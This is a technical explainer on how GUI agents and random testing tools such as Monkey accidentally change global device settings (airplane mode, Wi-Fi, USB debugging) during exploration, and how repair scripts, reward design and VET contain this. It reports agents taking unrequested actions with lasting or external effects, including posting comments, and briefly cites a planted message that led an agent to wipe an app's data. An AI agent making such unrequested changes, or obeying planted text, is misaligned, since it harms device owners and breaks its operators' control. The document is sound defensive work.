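# Side effects of GUI agents that change global device settings during automated exploration, and how to contain them

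## How exploring agents come to change device settings

A GUI agent is a program that operates software through its screen, tapping, clicking, typing and swiping much as a person would. Most current ones run on a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. The agent usually has a task from a user, but during exploration it has none. Developers instead have it use an app or a whole system to discover what the software does, whether to test it, to collect training data or to train the agent itself. While exploring, the agent can change global settings such as airplane mode, Wi-Fi, the system language and USB debugging. These settings affect the whole device, and a change to one persists after the action that made it. A change is a side effect if the goal of the run did not call for it.

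An agent exploring a news app on an Android phone can swipe down from the top of the screen to open quick settings, the panel with switches for Wi-Fi and airplane mode. If it taps the airplane icon and returns to the app, articles won't load for the rest of the run, and the log will record failures even though nothing is wrong with the app. *VET* (2021), a study of automated testing tools that get stuck in Android apps, describes the same problem with Monkey, a tool that taps at random. Monkey can hit the airplane icon, after which apps may show only requests to check the network. No published run has been found in which an explorer driven by a language model did this, but such an explorer can reach the switch, and the people who build explorers give them reasons to press it.

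### Why explorers press unfamiliar controls

An exploring agent runs in a loop. Its software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with a prompt. The model returns one action, such as a click at given coordinates. The software performs the action, waits for the screen to stop changing, and takes the next screenshot.

Exploring agents press controls to learn what they do, because a model often cannot tell from a picture. *GUI-explorer* (Xie, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 500 interface elements from 43 apps and found that GPT-4o misjudged the function of 18.2% of them. To address this, it has an agent try out the elements and record what happens. *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2025) prompts its explorer to interact with an icon or button even if the model does not know what the control does.

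Nica and colleagues also measured what an explorer gains by changing state. They ran agents on a copy of GitLab, a website for managing software projects, and counted the distinct functions each agent found in 2,000 actions. In the hardest version, the site had no users or projects, and the agent started logged out. An agent that only followed links, level by level, found 5.8% as many functions as human explorers had found in an hour on a fully populated copy. Nica and colleagues' own explorer, which fills in forms and creates accounts and projects, reached 76.4%. These are single runs, but the gap is wide enough to show why banning all lasting changes would defeat the purpose of exploring.

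Exploring agents are likely to open settings pages. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026) has "settings_configuration" as one of its three exploration patterns, and a sample goal in *GUI-explorer* is to open a music app's settings and enable its drive mode. Some designers are more careful. The prompt in *OS-Wizard* (2026), a system that explores specialised desktop software, asks for a conservative action, such as opening a menu or scrolling a panel, when the agent has neither an instruction nor a manual to follow.

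### A reward for visible change

Where developers train the explorer by reinforcement learning, the pressure to change things comes from the reward. Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *ScreenExplorer*, trained a model with three billion parameters to explore a Linux desktop. Eight desktops ran in parallel, each episode lasted ten actions, and the prompt set no task beyond exploring as much as possible. The simplest part of the reward is

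r = 1 − sim(o, o′)

where o is the screen before the action, o′ the screen after it, and sim their cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two are identical. A click that does nothing earns zero. A click that replaces the whole screen earns a lot.

The full reward is the sum of eight terms, none of which penalizes lasting damage. Two apply the formula above, once to the image and once to the text on the screen. Two more compare the screens before an action with all the screens that come after it in the episode. Another two measure surprise. A second model, the world model, predicts the next screen, and the reward increases with the difference between the prediction and the actual screen. The last two reward the agent for stating an intent that matches the text on the screen. The agent receives the sum only if its action has the correct format; otherwise the reward is zero.

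These formulas show how training could reward the airplane-mode tap, though Niu and colleagues report no such case. The tap changes only a small patch of the screen, so its immediate reward is small. But the forward-looking terms compare screens from before the tap with screens from after it. Articles and error messages look different, so a tap that turns every later article into an error message can score well on these terms. The first error page also earns a surprise bonus, because the world model predicted an article. Later taps on dead pages earn less because the screen hardly changes. However, the training method compares each action's own reward with the batch average, so these low rewards count against the later taps and not against the airplane-mode tap that caused the errors.

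Short episodes limit the harm, provided that the reset between them returns the device to a known starting state. Niu and colleagues write that each episode begins from the same initial desktop, and the pseudocode in their appendix includes a reset at the start of every episode, but they don't explain how the reset is done. The method matters because closing the open windows, unlike reloading a saved copy of the machine, would not restore its settings. The paper reports no change to a global setting. The closest case was at episode 70 of training, when the agent encountered a browser warning about DRM, the copy protection that some online video requires. The agent's stated intent was to enable DRM, but Niu and colleagues describe the double-click that followed as dismissing the warning.

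A badly chosen measure of exploration can encourage settings changes. Nica and colleagues give the example of an older metric that counts how many structurally distinct pages an explorer has seen. GitLab lets users pick a colour theme, and the choice alters a tag near the top of every page's code. Each page therefore counts as new under a new theme, so an explorer can raise its score by repeatedly switching themes. Partly for this reason, Nica and colleagues counted distinct functions instead.

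### What a screenshot leaves out

All these rewards depend on what the screen shows, which is only part of the device's state. The rest is hidden state, including an app's permissions and network access, the active account and background processes. Most of this can be seen only in menus that the agent may never open. Niu and colleagues treat exploration as a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each next state. They define the state as the screenshot plus the text on it. This definition fails once a hidden setting changes, because tapping a headline that opened an article ten minutes ago may now open an error message, even though the screen looks the same. They acknowledge that process status and system variables would also be suitable measures of state, but say that using them would take considerable engineering work.

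The gap affects what an explorer learns as well as what it does. *GUI-explorer* builds a store of notes about interface elements from triples of screen, action and next screen. It discards a triple if the two screens look alike, on the assumption that the action had no effect. An error message passes this filter because the screen did change. If the phone had gone offline, the agent could record that a search button displays a connection error. The system often appends later notes about the same button to the old one, so the false note can remain alongside a correct one. Xie and colleagues do not report this happening. Their algorithm returns the device to an earlier state before it tries the next branch, which might prevent the problem, but they do not specify what that restoration covers.

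### Four kinds of change

Side effects differ in how hard they are to reverse, and in whether anyone can see that there is something to reverse.

Some settings, such as Wi-Fi, airplane mode and dark theme, have a visible switch, so a change takes one tap to undo. The only difficulty is reading the switch correctly, and agents can misread it. In a case from *See, Think, Act* (2025), a model was told to turn on Wi-Fi, which was already on. It misread the switch as off, tapped it, and then kept toggling it until the task failed. Xie and colleagues describe a similar error in a dictionary app, where their agent did not recognise that a filled icon meant the word was already saved. It tapped the icon to save the word and removed it instead.

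Other changes cause faults that are hard to trace back to a setting. The clearest example is a per-app network restriction, which denies one app Wi-Fi, mobile or background data while the rest of the device stays online. On many Android phones the switches are on the app's page in the system settings, a few taps from its icon. After an agent has flipped one, the app may load nothing while the status bar shows a good signal and the browser works, so the app itself appears broken. A script that checks airplane mode finds it off and misses the fault. No published run is known in which an agent set such a restriction, so this is a possible mechanism and not a recorded incident. The closest documented behaviour is in *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025), where a planted message led an agent to treat an app as corrupted and clear all its data in the system settings.

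Android's own diagnostics have mistaken a block on a single app for a network fault, even though they have much more information than an agent gets from a screenshot. The system watches for data stalls, periods in which a connection is nominally up but no traffic gets through, and it used to raise false alarms when a firewall was blocking the traffic. Lai's *Skip traffic of networking-blocked uid in data stall detection* (2023), a change to Android's code, fixed this by making the detector ignore apps whose access is blocked.

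The phone has the information needed to tell them apart. A copy of Android's source code published by the e Foundation lists separate reasons for a block, including battery saver, a locked-down VPN and a restriction set by the user. The Android Developers reference manual describes a callback, a message from the system to an app, that reports when the app's access to a network is blocked or unblocked. Before this callback existed, the only event an app received was an error on a connection already in use, according to junyulai's *Add new callback to inform blocking of network on specific uid*. An app can also check whether Data Saver, Android's switch for limiting background data, applies to it, as Android Developers' *Optimize network data usage* explains. All this information goes to the app, so an agent that works from screenshots sees it only if the app's developers chose to display it.

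Without that knowledge, agents tend to keep trying. *GUITester* (2026), which uses agents to look for defects in apps, found that two existing agents repeated the same action on an unresponsive element until a rule ended the task, because they could not tell a slow action from one that would never take effect. *Hi-Agent* (2025) reports a run in which an unstable network led the agent to retry a page until it ran out of steps. Whoever reads the logs afterwards can also misjudge why a run failed. The grading prompt in *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), a study of why phone agents fail, classifies network outages and missing permissions as "environment_or_evaluator", separate from the agent's planning mistakes. That is sensible for a real outage, but it would be wrong if the agent had caused the outage many steps earlier.

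A settings change can also cut the connection the controller works through. Many explorers run on a computer and reach the phone through adb, the Android Debug Bridge, a command-line channel for controlling and inspecting an Android device. Over a cable, adb depends on USB debugging, a switch in the phone's settings. If an explorer turns it off, the computer can no longer send taps, take screenshots or issue the command to turn it back on, so someone has to do that by hand on the phone. Airplane mode can have the same result when adb runs over Wi-Fi, but over a cable the explorer can turn it off again with one tap. Agents that run on the phone can lose other channels. *Coati* (2026), an agent installed as an ordinary Android app, acts through the accessibility service, an interface meant for assistive software. Its developers found that checking results with uiautomator, a tool for automated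 Android testing, suspended that service, so they now read the phone's state through the agent.

Finally, external effects take place outside the device, such as a sent message, a payment or a public comment. Restoring the phone does not undo them, as *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) notes about social media posts. Some exploration prompts encourage such effects. *Okara* (2026), which looks for security flaws in apps' network traffic, tells its agent to try all possible actions and to make sure it triggers logins, searches and comments. The prompt Xie and colleagues use to generate exploration goals includes posting "Great content!" under a recommended video as an example to follow. A larger model that Niu and colleagues trained went from choosing a product in an online shop to putting it in the cart. Nica and colleagues blocked ways out of their GitLab copy beforehand. They sent links to other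 sites and file-upload dialogs to a dead-end page, and disabled logging out in the two versions that started logged in.

### How far one tap spreads

For changes that a reset can reverse, the damage depends on how long the run goes on before the reset comes. A simple model gives a sense of the size. Suppose that every step has the same probability p of switching the network off and that nothing switches it back on. The network survives T steps with probability (1−p)^T, so the chance of at least one switch in T steps is

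1 − (1−p)^T

A step runs online if none of the steps before it hit the switch, which for step t has probability (1−p)^(t−1). Averaging this over all T steps gives the expected online share, [1−(1−p)^T]/(pT). The expected share of steps run offline is the remainder:

1 − [1−(1−p)^T]/(pT)

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.001, or one accident per thousand steps. A run of 500 steps then has about a 39% chance of losing the network, and the expected offline share is about 21%, or 106 steps. About six runs in ten never lose the network, while the rest lose more than half their steps on average. With only a handful of such runs, a measured difference between two apps or two agents may therefore reflect which runs happened to lose the network.

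| Steps between resets | Chance of a switch before the reset | Expected share of steps offline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (an episode in *ScreenExplorer*) | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 39% | 21% |
| 2,000 (a run on the GitLab copy) | 86% | 57% |

Resetting every 50 steps cuts the average loss in a 500-step run from 106 steps to about 12. The chance of at least one switch during the run is still 39%, but fewer steps are lost after it. When the share of steps lost is small, it is roughly pT/2, where p is the chance of a switch at each step and T is the number of steps between resets, so halving the interval halves the loss. *ScreenSearch* (2026), which explores Windows programs in virtual machines, fully resets the machines between runs to keep leftover state from building up.

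Real agents may spend more or less time offline than the model predicts. An agent that seeks novelty is more likely to press a switch the first time it sees it than the tenth, so p will not stay constant. An agent may also turn the network back on by accident, but this is a poor substitute for a reset. If an offline agent hits the switch as often as an online one, the expected offline share over 500 steps falls only from 21% to 18%.

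The calculation also assumes that the reset restores the setting. Closing the app or returning to the home screen leaves airplane mode on, so the next episode starts offline. Fifty episodes of ten steps each are then no better than a single run of 500 steps.

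## Monkey: random testing that switched phones offline

Developers use Monkey, a command-line tool in Android's developer kit, to find crashes. It sends random input to a phone or emulator, mostly taps, swipes and key presses. It doesn't interpret the screen, so it can press any control it reaches. Years before language models began operating phones, Android engineers and malware researchers found that Monkey was switching them offline, and they developed the first fixes.

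A user starts Monkey through adb and sets the number of events. Options control the pause between events, the mix of event types and the seed, a number that fixes the random sequence so that a run can be repeated. According to the programming blog Armed Pineapple, 15% of events are taps and 10% are drags across the screen by default, and most of the rest are key presses. When a run ends normally, Monkey leaves the device in the state that followed the last event, according to the Android Developers documentation, so any setting it has changed stays changed.

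### Why a package limit leaves quick settings open

Testers usually confine Monkey to one app by passing the app's package name with the option `-p`. The official documentation describes this limit in terms of activities, the separate screens that make up an app. Monkey blocks attempts to navigate to another package, so the system visits only activities in the permitted one.

Android draws the quick settings panel over the current activity instead of starting a new one, so Monkey has no activity start to block. Android Open Source Project's *IActivityController.aidl* (2009), the interface that test tools use to monitor the system, has the same gap. It lets a tool refuse a navigation only when the system is about to start an activity or return to one. Its other four functions handle crashes and hangs, and none of them receives the position of a tap.

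Armed Pineapple warns that the `-p` flag does not keep Monkey out of other parts of Android, and suggests reducing or disabling drag events, which include swipes from the edge of the screen. This also limits dragging inside the app, so Monkey may miss content that a user would scroll to.

A package limit does help with the full Settings app, whose pages are activities. *Improve monkey to exclude some component in test* (Shi, 2009) describes how Monkey, running without one, opened the USB settings and switched the phone from adb mode to mass storage, so the desktop computer lost control of the device. Shi proposed an option, `-x`, to exclude individual activities. The current documentation lists no such option, and it would not have covered quick settings, because Shi's code ran at the same point as the package check, when an activity starts.

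### Repairs to Android's own tests

Manufacturers run Android's compatibility tests to show that a device behaves as Android should, and some of these tests use Monkey. In November 2012 a Google engineer changed the Monkey tests because Monkey was "sometimes toggling airplane mode via quick settings" (Muramatsu, 2012, *Prevent monkey tests from toggling airplane mode*). The change gave the test app a full-screen theme, which hides the status bar from which the quick settings panel opens, and deactivated some events. In the commit message, Muramatsu does not name the events or say how often the problem had occurred.

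This remedy requires changing the app's theme, so people who test other people's apps need something outside the app. In *how to prevent monkey to open status bar*, a question-and-answer thread for programmers, one contributor points out that Monkey cannot avoid an area of the screen. Another offers a small app that covers the status bar with an invisible barrier, and reports that it works well in Monkey tests.

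Maintainers also removed hazards one at a time. Google's published log of changes to Monkey includes "Prevent monkey from turning off the screen" and "Really don't send POWER or ENDCALL", which are two hardware keys. In May 2013, the developer keunyoung (2013) took a different approach in *rename monkey package to run it last*, moving the Monkey test to the end of the sequence because it might rotate the screen or cause "other problems", and setting the share of rotation events to zero. Running the riskiest test last takes almost no effort and protects the earlier tests from changes nobody has anticipated. It does not protect the Monkey test from its own side effects, and it cannot help an explorer that has to run many sessions one after another.

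Tests without random input can cause the same kind of damage. One of Android's performance tests turned Wi-Fi off during setup and never turned it back on, so later tests that needed Wi-Fi failed. *Do not turn Wifi off for sustained performance test* (Oportus, 2017) fixed this by deleting the line that disconnected Wi-Fi, which had made no significant difference to the measurement. The commit message adds a general rule that tests should not change the global system state. An explorer learns partly by changing things, so it cannot fully follow that rule, and its developers have to restore the state afterwards.

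### Monkey on phones used for malware analysis

The most detailed account of Monkey changing settings comes from research on malware. In *Improving Dynamic Analysis of Android Apps Using Hybrid Test Input Generation*, Alzaylaee, Yerima and Sezer (2017) ran 2,444 apps, half malicious and half benign, on real phones and recorded which Android functions each app called. Malicious code may wait for a user's action or an internet connection before doing anything, so the analysis can miss it if the phone goes offline.

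They ran every app in three ways. The first used Monkey alone, set to send 4,000 events per app. The second used DroidBot, which reads the structure of the screen and aims its actions at particular elements. The third, their hybrid method, ran Monkey and then DroidBot. The phones were Elephone P9000s with Android 6.0, connected to Wi-Fi, and each had a SIM card with credit for calls, texts and mobile data.

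In preliminary tests, Monkey turned on airplane mode "quite frequently" because the menu was only a few touches away. It sometimes turned off Wi-Fi too. Alzaylaee and colleagues write that Wi-Fi then stayed off unless random events turned it back on, which was very rare. They also list the loss of USB debugging among Monkey's drawbacks, but only as a possibility, and give no instance from their own runs. Their command confined Monkey to the app's package, which should have blocked the developer options page that contains the USB debugging switch. Shi's report is better evidence that Monkey can cut off its own controller.

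Turning on airplane mode would have done more harm than the other observed change, turning off Wi-Fi. Airplane mode cut off both Wi-Fi and the mobile network, so an app could neither reach its server nor send a text. With only Wi-Fi off, a phone with a working SIM card and mobile data turned on could have stayed online.

### The repair script, line by line

To keep the phones online, Alzaylaee and colleagues wrote a short Python script that sends commands through adb. The airplane-mode part begins with

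`adb shell settings put global airplane_mode_on 0`

This command writes 0 (off) to Android's stored airplane mode setting, whatever its current value. The variable that holds the command is called `airPlaneModeStatus`, but the command does not read the status.

Changing the stored value is not enough to turn the radios back on, so the next command announces the change to the rest of the system:

`adb shell am broadcast -a android.intent.action.AIRPLANE_MODE --ez state false`

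A broadcast is a message that Android delivers to every component registered to receive it. The last three words attach a true-or-false value named "state", set to false. (The published listing has one hyphen before "ez", but the command needs two.) The script then prints that airplane mode is off, without checking that either command worked.

The Wi-Fi part does first check whether Wi-Fi is on, using `dumpsys`, an Android command that reports the state of system services. If Wi-Fi is off, the script simulates presses of keys 19 and 23. Beebird's *Shell script to toggle airplane mode on connected device* shows that, on a settings page, key 19 (up) moves the focus to the first switch and key 23 (centre) presses it. The check matters because pressing the switch would turn Wi-Fi off if it were already on. The method also depends on the page layout. Alzaylaee and colleagues note that some devices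 may need key 20 (down) instead of 19.

The checks run before each app's analysis. In the hybrid method, they also run before and after Monkey, so that DroidBot starts with the phone online. An accident during one app's run therefore does not carry over to the next of the 2,444 apps. However, no check runs while Monkey is sending events.

### What the study cannot tell

Alzaylaee and colleagues do not report how many Monkey runs ended in airplane mode. The airplane-mode script would have provided that count if it had read and logged the setting before overwriting it, but it never read the setting.

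The main comparison does not measure the effect of being offline either. The hybrid method recorded more activity than Monkey alone, and one of the largest differences was in a function that sends web requests. It appeared in the logs of 56 benign apps under Monkey and 264 under the hybrid method. Among malicious apps, the numbers were 89 and 188. Lost connections might explain part of this difference, but functions that need no network also appeared more often under the hybrid method. For example, the number of malicious apps that checked whether a file exists rose from 477 to 667.

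DroidBot is the more likely cause of much of the gain. Used alone, it recorded the web-request function in 133 malicious apps, compared with Monkey's 89. The hybrid method also gave each app more input, since it added DroidBot's actions to Monkey's 4,000 events. An app can also call the function while offline and receive an error, so a logged call does not prove that the phone was connected. To isolate the effect of keeping the network on, someone would have to run Monkey twice on the same apps with the same seeds, once with the network held on and once without.

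The same uncertainty affects any study that uses Monkey as a baseline, as researchers still do. *Improving Mobile User Interface Testing with Model Driven Monkey Search* (2026) compares Monkey with a tool that taps only on controls in the app. The study averages Monkey's results over ten runs of 500 events, so any run in which the device went offline could lower Monkey's score.

### Where check-and-restore falls short

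This kind of script repairs only the settings its author thought of. One that restores airplane mode and Wi-Fi will leave a changed language or a per-app network restriction in place. The script also needs a working connection to the phone, so it can't repair anything once USB debugging is off.

The time between checks is a second weakness. In the previous section's model, at one accident per 1,000 events, a phone has a 98% chance of going offline during a run of 4,000 events, and on average 75% of the events happen offline. At one accident per 10,000 events, the figures are 33% and 18%. Both rates are illustrative, since nobody has published a measured one, but they show that checking only between apps can leave much of a long run unusable.

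Checking more often shortens the offline period and adds little time, since reading a setting through adb is quick compared with waiting for a model to choose where to tap. For Monkey, a tester could split 4,000 events into 40 batches of 100 and check after each batch. If one event in 1,000 accidentally took the phone offline, the expected share of events run offline would then fall from 75% to about 5%. Each batch would need its own seed, because reusing a seed would repeat the same events. Monkey would also need to resume where it left off, or the shorter runs would explore less deeply.

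*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2022), a study of encrypted traffic in Android apps, notes that apps with the right permission could switch Wi-Fi off themselves. Its controller turns Wi-Fi back on and also corrects the screen's rotation, because a rotated screen can make a click land in the wrong place. Restoring a setting does not show whether the agent or the app changed it, so an explorer would benefit from a log that pairs each change with the preceding action, which would help to distinguish the two.

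A fixed target value can also be wrong, because a script that always turns the network on will spoil a test meant to run offline. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* describes a more careful procedure for testing agent-generated tools. A test that changes a device setting first reads the original value, then makes the change, verifies it where possible and restores the original. If the test cannot establish the exact starting value, it should leave the setting in a conservative safe state. This works when the setting to be changed is known in advance. When an explorer taps an unfamiliar icon, the affected setting is not known beforehand, so the explorer's controller would have to record all the settings of interest before the run.

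### Commands for current Android versions

The airplane-mode commands in the 2017 script depended on an old version of Android. The phones ran Android 6.0, and *Adjusting Network Connection*, an older guide to Appium, gives Android 6 as the last version on which that widely used testing framework could change airplane mode. In the forum post *below airplane mode command is working in n os*, the user AC Question reported that the same two commands stopped working on Samsung phones after an update to Android 7.

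This kind of failure can be hard to notice. If Android accepts the new stored value but rejects the broadcast, the setting may read "off" while the radios stay disconnected, and the 2017 script would still print that airplane mode was off.

The command to use on current versions is

`adb shell cmd connectivity airplane-mode disable`

The airplane mode command works without root access, the unrestricted control that phones normally withhold from their users. West wrote it in *add airplane mode shell commands to connectivity* and later merged it into the development branch for Android 9. Some phones with Android 9 may not let an ordinary adb connection use it, so a script for older phones should test it first.

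The command turns airplane mode on if "enable" replaces "disable". With neither word, it prints the current state, so a script can log an accidental change before reversing it. West's code reads this state from the stored setting and does not test whether data can get through. A script that also loads a known web page can detect a dead connection that the setting does not show. If another program loads the page, though, the test will not detect a restriction on the app under test.

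For Wi-Fi, `adb shell svc wifi enable` replaces the key presses. *Hidden in Plain Sight* used this command, which requests a definite state, so running it twice does no harm. Mobile data is harder to change on real phones because, according to Appium's older guide, doing so requires root access from Android 5 onwards. Test frameworks have also moved away from simply flipping the current state. WebdriverIO's *toggleAirplaneMode* used to do this but now requires the caller to specify on or off.

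### The "monkey" flag

Repair scripts cannot undo external effects such as a phone call, but Android lets apps detect automated testing and avoid causing them. An app can call `isUserAMonkey()`, which returns true when the interface is "being messed with by a monkey", according to Android Developers' *ActivityManager* reference page.

An engineer added the function after a test phone dialled 911, so that software could block certain actions during tests, including phone calls and device resets. The account comes from Haase's *Androids* (2022), a history of the team that built Android, in a passage that lawgimenez quotes on Hacker News. Monkey was running in a laboratory that eventually held more than 400 devices, and the man in charge walked in one day to hear an emergency operator asking what was wrong.

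The flag can also protect settings. In the status bar thread, one contributor suggests that an app hide the bar whenever the function returns true. That would have much the same effect as the 2012 full-screen theme, but only during tests.

Other test tools can set the flag too, but they must do so explicitly. Source code published by the e Foundation includes a function, `setRunAsMonkey`, for tools that operate apps through Android's automation interface. The flag is off by default, and the function's description lists calling 911 and posting on public forums as actions an app might avoid when it is on. Since Hackborn's change *Fix issue #27385109*, a tool that monitors the start of activities counts as a monkey only if it identifies itself as one. Previously, any such tool counted.

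An agent that only sends taps through adb does neither of these things, so apps will treat its taps as a person's. Its developers could raise the flag with the `-m` option, which Hackborn's change added to an adb command that monitors activities. Running that command with `-m` alongside the agent should make `isUserAMonkey()` return true.

Even then, the protection covers only what each app's developers chose to block. If an app disables its call button during tests, the explorer cannot learn what the button does. In malware research, a malicious app could also read the flag and hide its harmful behavior until the test ends.

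## VET: finding the action that trapped a testing tool

VET is a system that improves Android testing tools. It searches the recording of a finished run for the point where exploration went wrong, assumes that the action just before that point caused the problem, and blocks that action in later runs. Unlike a repair script, it needs no list of settings to watch.

*VET* uses the term "exploration tarpit" for when a testing tool gets stuck for a long time in a small part of an app. Its main example is an hour-long test of Microsoft OneNote with APE, a tool that keeps a model of the screens it has seen and the actions it has tried. VET's developers logged in by hand before the test began. APE opened seven of the app's 76 activities within about two minutes, but only two more in the rest of the hour.

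After those two minutes, APE went to the settings, opened the account page and tapped "Sign Out". OneNote asked for confirmation, and APE tapped "Cancel". That left one button in the dialog untried, so APE tapped "Sign Out" again and then "OK", which signed it out. Without a valid username and password, APE could not get back into the app, and it spent the remaining 58 minutes around the login screen.

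A rule against tapping "Sign Out" would have kept the tool from getting trapped in this run. VET argues that such rules don't generalise, because someone has to know about each trap in advance and update the rules as apps change.

### From a recorded run to a blocked button

VET first lets the testing tool run as usual while a component called Toller records every screen and action. Toller stores each screen as a tree of interface elements. VET compares screens by the types and identifiers of their visible elements and ignores the text, because otherwise every letter typed into a search box would count as a new screen.

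VET then looks for two patterns. The OneNote run is an example of exploration space partition, in which one action cuts the tool off from most of the app for the rest of the run. To find that action, VET tries each possible cut in the recording, except in about the last ten minutes, and calculates

score = R + [2σ(D/d − 1) − 1]

R is the share of screens after the cut that the tool had seen before it. D is the number of distinct screens after the cut, and d is the number in about the last ten minutes of the run. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), keeps the part in brackets between 0 and 1, so both parts of the score have equal weight. VET picks the cut with the lowest score. R is low if the tool never returns to its old screens, and the part in brackets is low if the tool was already confined to its final few screens soon after the cut.

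Suppose a tool visits 40 distinct screens, logs itself out and then keeps revisiting 12 others, ten of which appear in the last ten minutes. A cut at the logout has R = 0 and D/d = 1.2, for a score of 0.10. An earlier cut, with 20 of the first 40 screens after it, has D/d = 3.2 and scores at least 0.80. A cut made after the tool has seen all 12 login screens has R = 1 and scores at least 1. VET picks the logout because it has the lowest score. It then accepts the cut only if the tool saw more distinct screens before it than after it.

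In excessive local exploration, the tool can get out of the trap but takes a long time to do so. Monkey tapped "START" in the running app Nike Run Club and then needed 22 minutes to leave that part of the app. It had to press the back key and then hit "OK" in a dialog, but any tap outside the dialog dismissed it. For this pattern, VET groups screens that differ by no more than three added elements. It then looks for the stretch of the recording with the lowest value of

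number of screen groups / total number of screens

A low value means the tool took many actions but saw little. VET reports the stretch if it lasts at least ten minutes, then searches the rest of the recording for others.

Finally, VET identifies the control that the tool used just before the tarpit began. In later runs, Toller disables this control whenever it appears. If the action involved no control, as with the back key, VET restarts the app whenever the screen where the action took place appears. It also restarts the app if the tool reaches one of the screens that appeared most often during excessive local exploration.

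### How much time the tools lost

The VET evaluation covered three tools, APE, Monkey and WCTester (a refinement of Monkey), on 16 popular apps. Each tool ran on each app three times, for an hour each time, for a total of 144 hours. VET reported 131 tarpits with an average length of 27 minutes. The longest lasted 59 minutes of a one-hour run. Reported tarpits can overlap, so adding up their lengths could overstate the total time lost.

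The developers then examined every report by hand and found a cause for 96 of them:

| Cause | APE | Monkey | WCTester | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging out, or an equivalent | 14 | 5 | 3 | 22 |
| Repeating the same actions or restarts | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| App unresponsive after a tap on an advertisement | 2 | 11 | 0 | 13 |
| Network disconnected | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Exit hard to find | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
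| Changing text mistaken for new screens | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Other faults in the tools | 13 | 2 | 2 | 17 |

The network row is the closest thing to a published rate for how often Monkey accidentally turns on airplane mode. For five of the 16 apps, the longest tarpit in Monkey's three hours of testing was a lost connection. *VET* does not trace each disconnection to a particular tap, but APE and WCTester had no such cases on the same apps, which suggests that Monkey's taps were the cause rather than an unreliable network. The true number may be higher, since VET counts only tarpits that last at least ten minutes. *VET* also reports a search for missed tarpits, but it covered only those caused by logouts and advertisements.

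To measure the benefit of blocking, the developers compared groups of six one-hour runs. Every group included the three original runs. The other three were unguided in the baseline group. In the remaining groups, VET blocked the way into either the longest tarpit or up to three tarpits per app during those three runs. Coverage is the number of distinct methods, or units of program code, that ran at least once.

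| Tool | Change in coverage, longest tarpit blocked | Change in coverage, up to three blocked | Distinct crashes found: baseline / longest / up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE | +2.5% | +4.4% | 17 / 28 / 35 |
| Monkey | +12.1% | +15.3% | 11 / 19 / 23 |
| WCTester | +11.3% | +8.5% | 9 / 15 / 17 |

WCTester's coverage gain shrank when VET blocked more of the tarpits it had reported, mostly because of Spotify. Blocking just the longest reported tarpit in Spotify raised coverage by 55%, but blocking all three raised it by only 3.9%. The third was a false alarm, and blocking it made VET restart Spotify whenever one of the app's major functions appeared.

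Part of the average gain may be unrelated to tarpits. VET's developers gave each tool a constant random seed for each app, so the unguided repeats may have repeated much of the original runs' exploration. Disabling any button would have made a tool explore differently. A control group with randomly chosen buttons disabled would have shown how much this contributed to the gain.

### Escaping instead of blocking

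Khan, Wang and colleagues (2024), one of whom was VET's lead developer, raise two objections to it in *Aurora*. A tester has to run the testing tool once to find the tarpits and again to avoid them, and whatever lies behind a disabled button stays unexplored. The coverage figures above already account for the time spent on the first runs, since both sides of the comparison had six hours. The second objection is harder to answer, because some tarpits are login pages or forms with much of the app behind them.

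Aurora steps in when a testing tool has spent ten seconds on one screen. It classifies the screen, for example as a login page or an advertisement, and performs a prepared series of actions to get past it. Its developers ran Aurora and VET for six hours each on 17 apps, and Aurora covered on average 19.6% more methods.

A language model can replace the prepared actions. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Random Testing via LLM-powered UI Tarpit Escaping for Mobile Apps*, measured the problem on 12 apps and found that, on most of them, random testing spent nearly half its time in tarpits. They defined a tarpit as more than eight similar screenshots in a row. Their system asks GPT-4o to choose a way out from the controls on the current screen, then returns to random testing. It escaped 72.9% of the 582 confirmed tarpits in a sample of runs.

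Neither kind of escape is likely to reconnect a phone. Aurora's prepared actions fill in forms, close advertisements and, as a last resort, restart the app. The language model can choose "Retry" on an error page, but it cannot open quick settings unless the page has a button for it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector also misses loops that pass through several different-looking screens, so it could miss a tool moving among different error pages.

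### Applying the method to global settings

*VET* does not report whether blocking helped in the 11 network cases. The analysis below of the tool's value against settings changes is therefore an inference from how it works, not a finding of the paper.

VET's main advantage is that nobody has to identify the dangerous control in advance. If a tap restricted one app's network access, for example, VET could detect that the app had shown almost nothing but error pages since then.

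However, VET measures how varied the exploration is and does not check the state of the device. An offline phone may still show plenty of new screens, such as saved articles, menus and error pages. If the tool reaches more distinct screens after losing the network than before, VET's final check rules out a partition at that point. This is most likely when the network is lost early, which also affects the largest part of the run. The tool could then collect an hour of misleading data without triggering a report. An offline note-taking app might work almost normally, so VET would find no tarpit and the setting would stay changed.

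Even when VET finds a tarpit, it may identify the wrong action as the cause. Signing out of OneNote changed the screen at once, but after a tap on the airplane icon, an app may keep showing stored content for several minutes, until the tool opens an article that the phone has not saved. The tarpit would seem to start with the tap on the article's headline, so VET would disable the headline and leave the airplane switch enabled.

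VET may also be unable to record a tap on the switch or disable it. *An Infrastructure Approach to Improving Effectiveness of Android UI Testing Tools* (Wang, Lam and Xie, 2021) explains that Toller runs inside the same virtual machine as the app under test and reads the app's memory directly. The quick settings panel belongs to a separate program, so Toller may not have access to it. If the tap isn't recorded, VET would identify the last recorded action as the cause, even though that action may have been harmless.

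Blocking one control does not protect a setting that can be changed through several. In Nike Run Club, Monkey still reached the same trap through other entrances when VET blocked only one. Airplane mode has a switch in quick settings and another in the Settings app, and VET would have to identify each from a separate failure.

VET requires a failed run, which is a smaller problem on an emulator than on a phone in use. On an emulator, testing can start again after a lost hour. On a phone, the first run may already have sent a message or signed the user out. Without a reset, the phone would also still be offline when the second run started, so that run's recording would contain no normal exploration for VET to compare with the rest.

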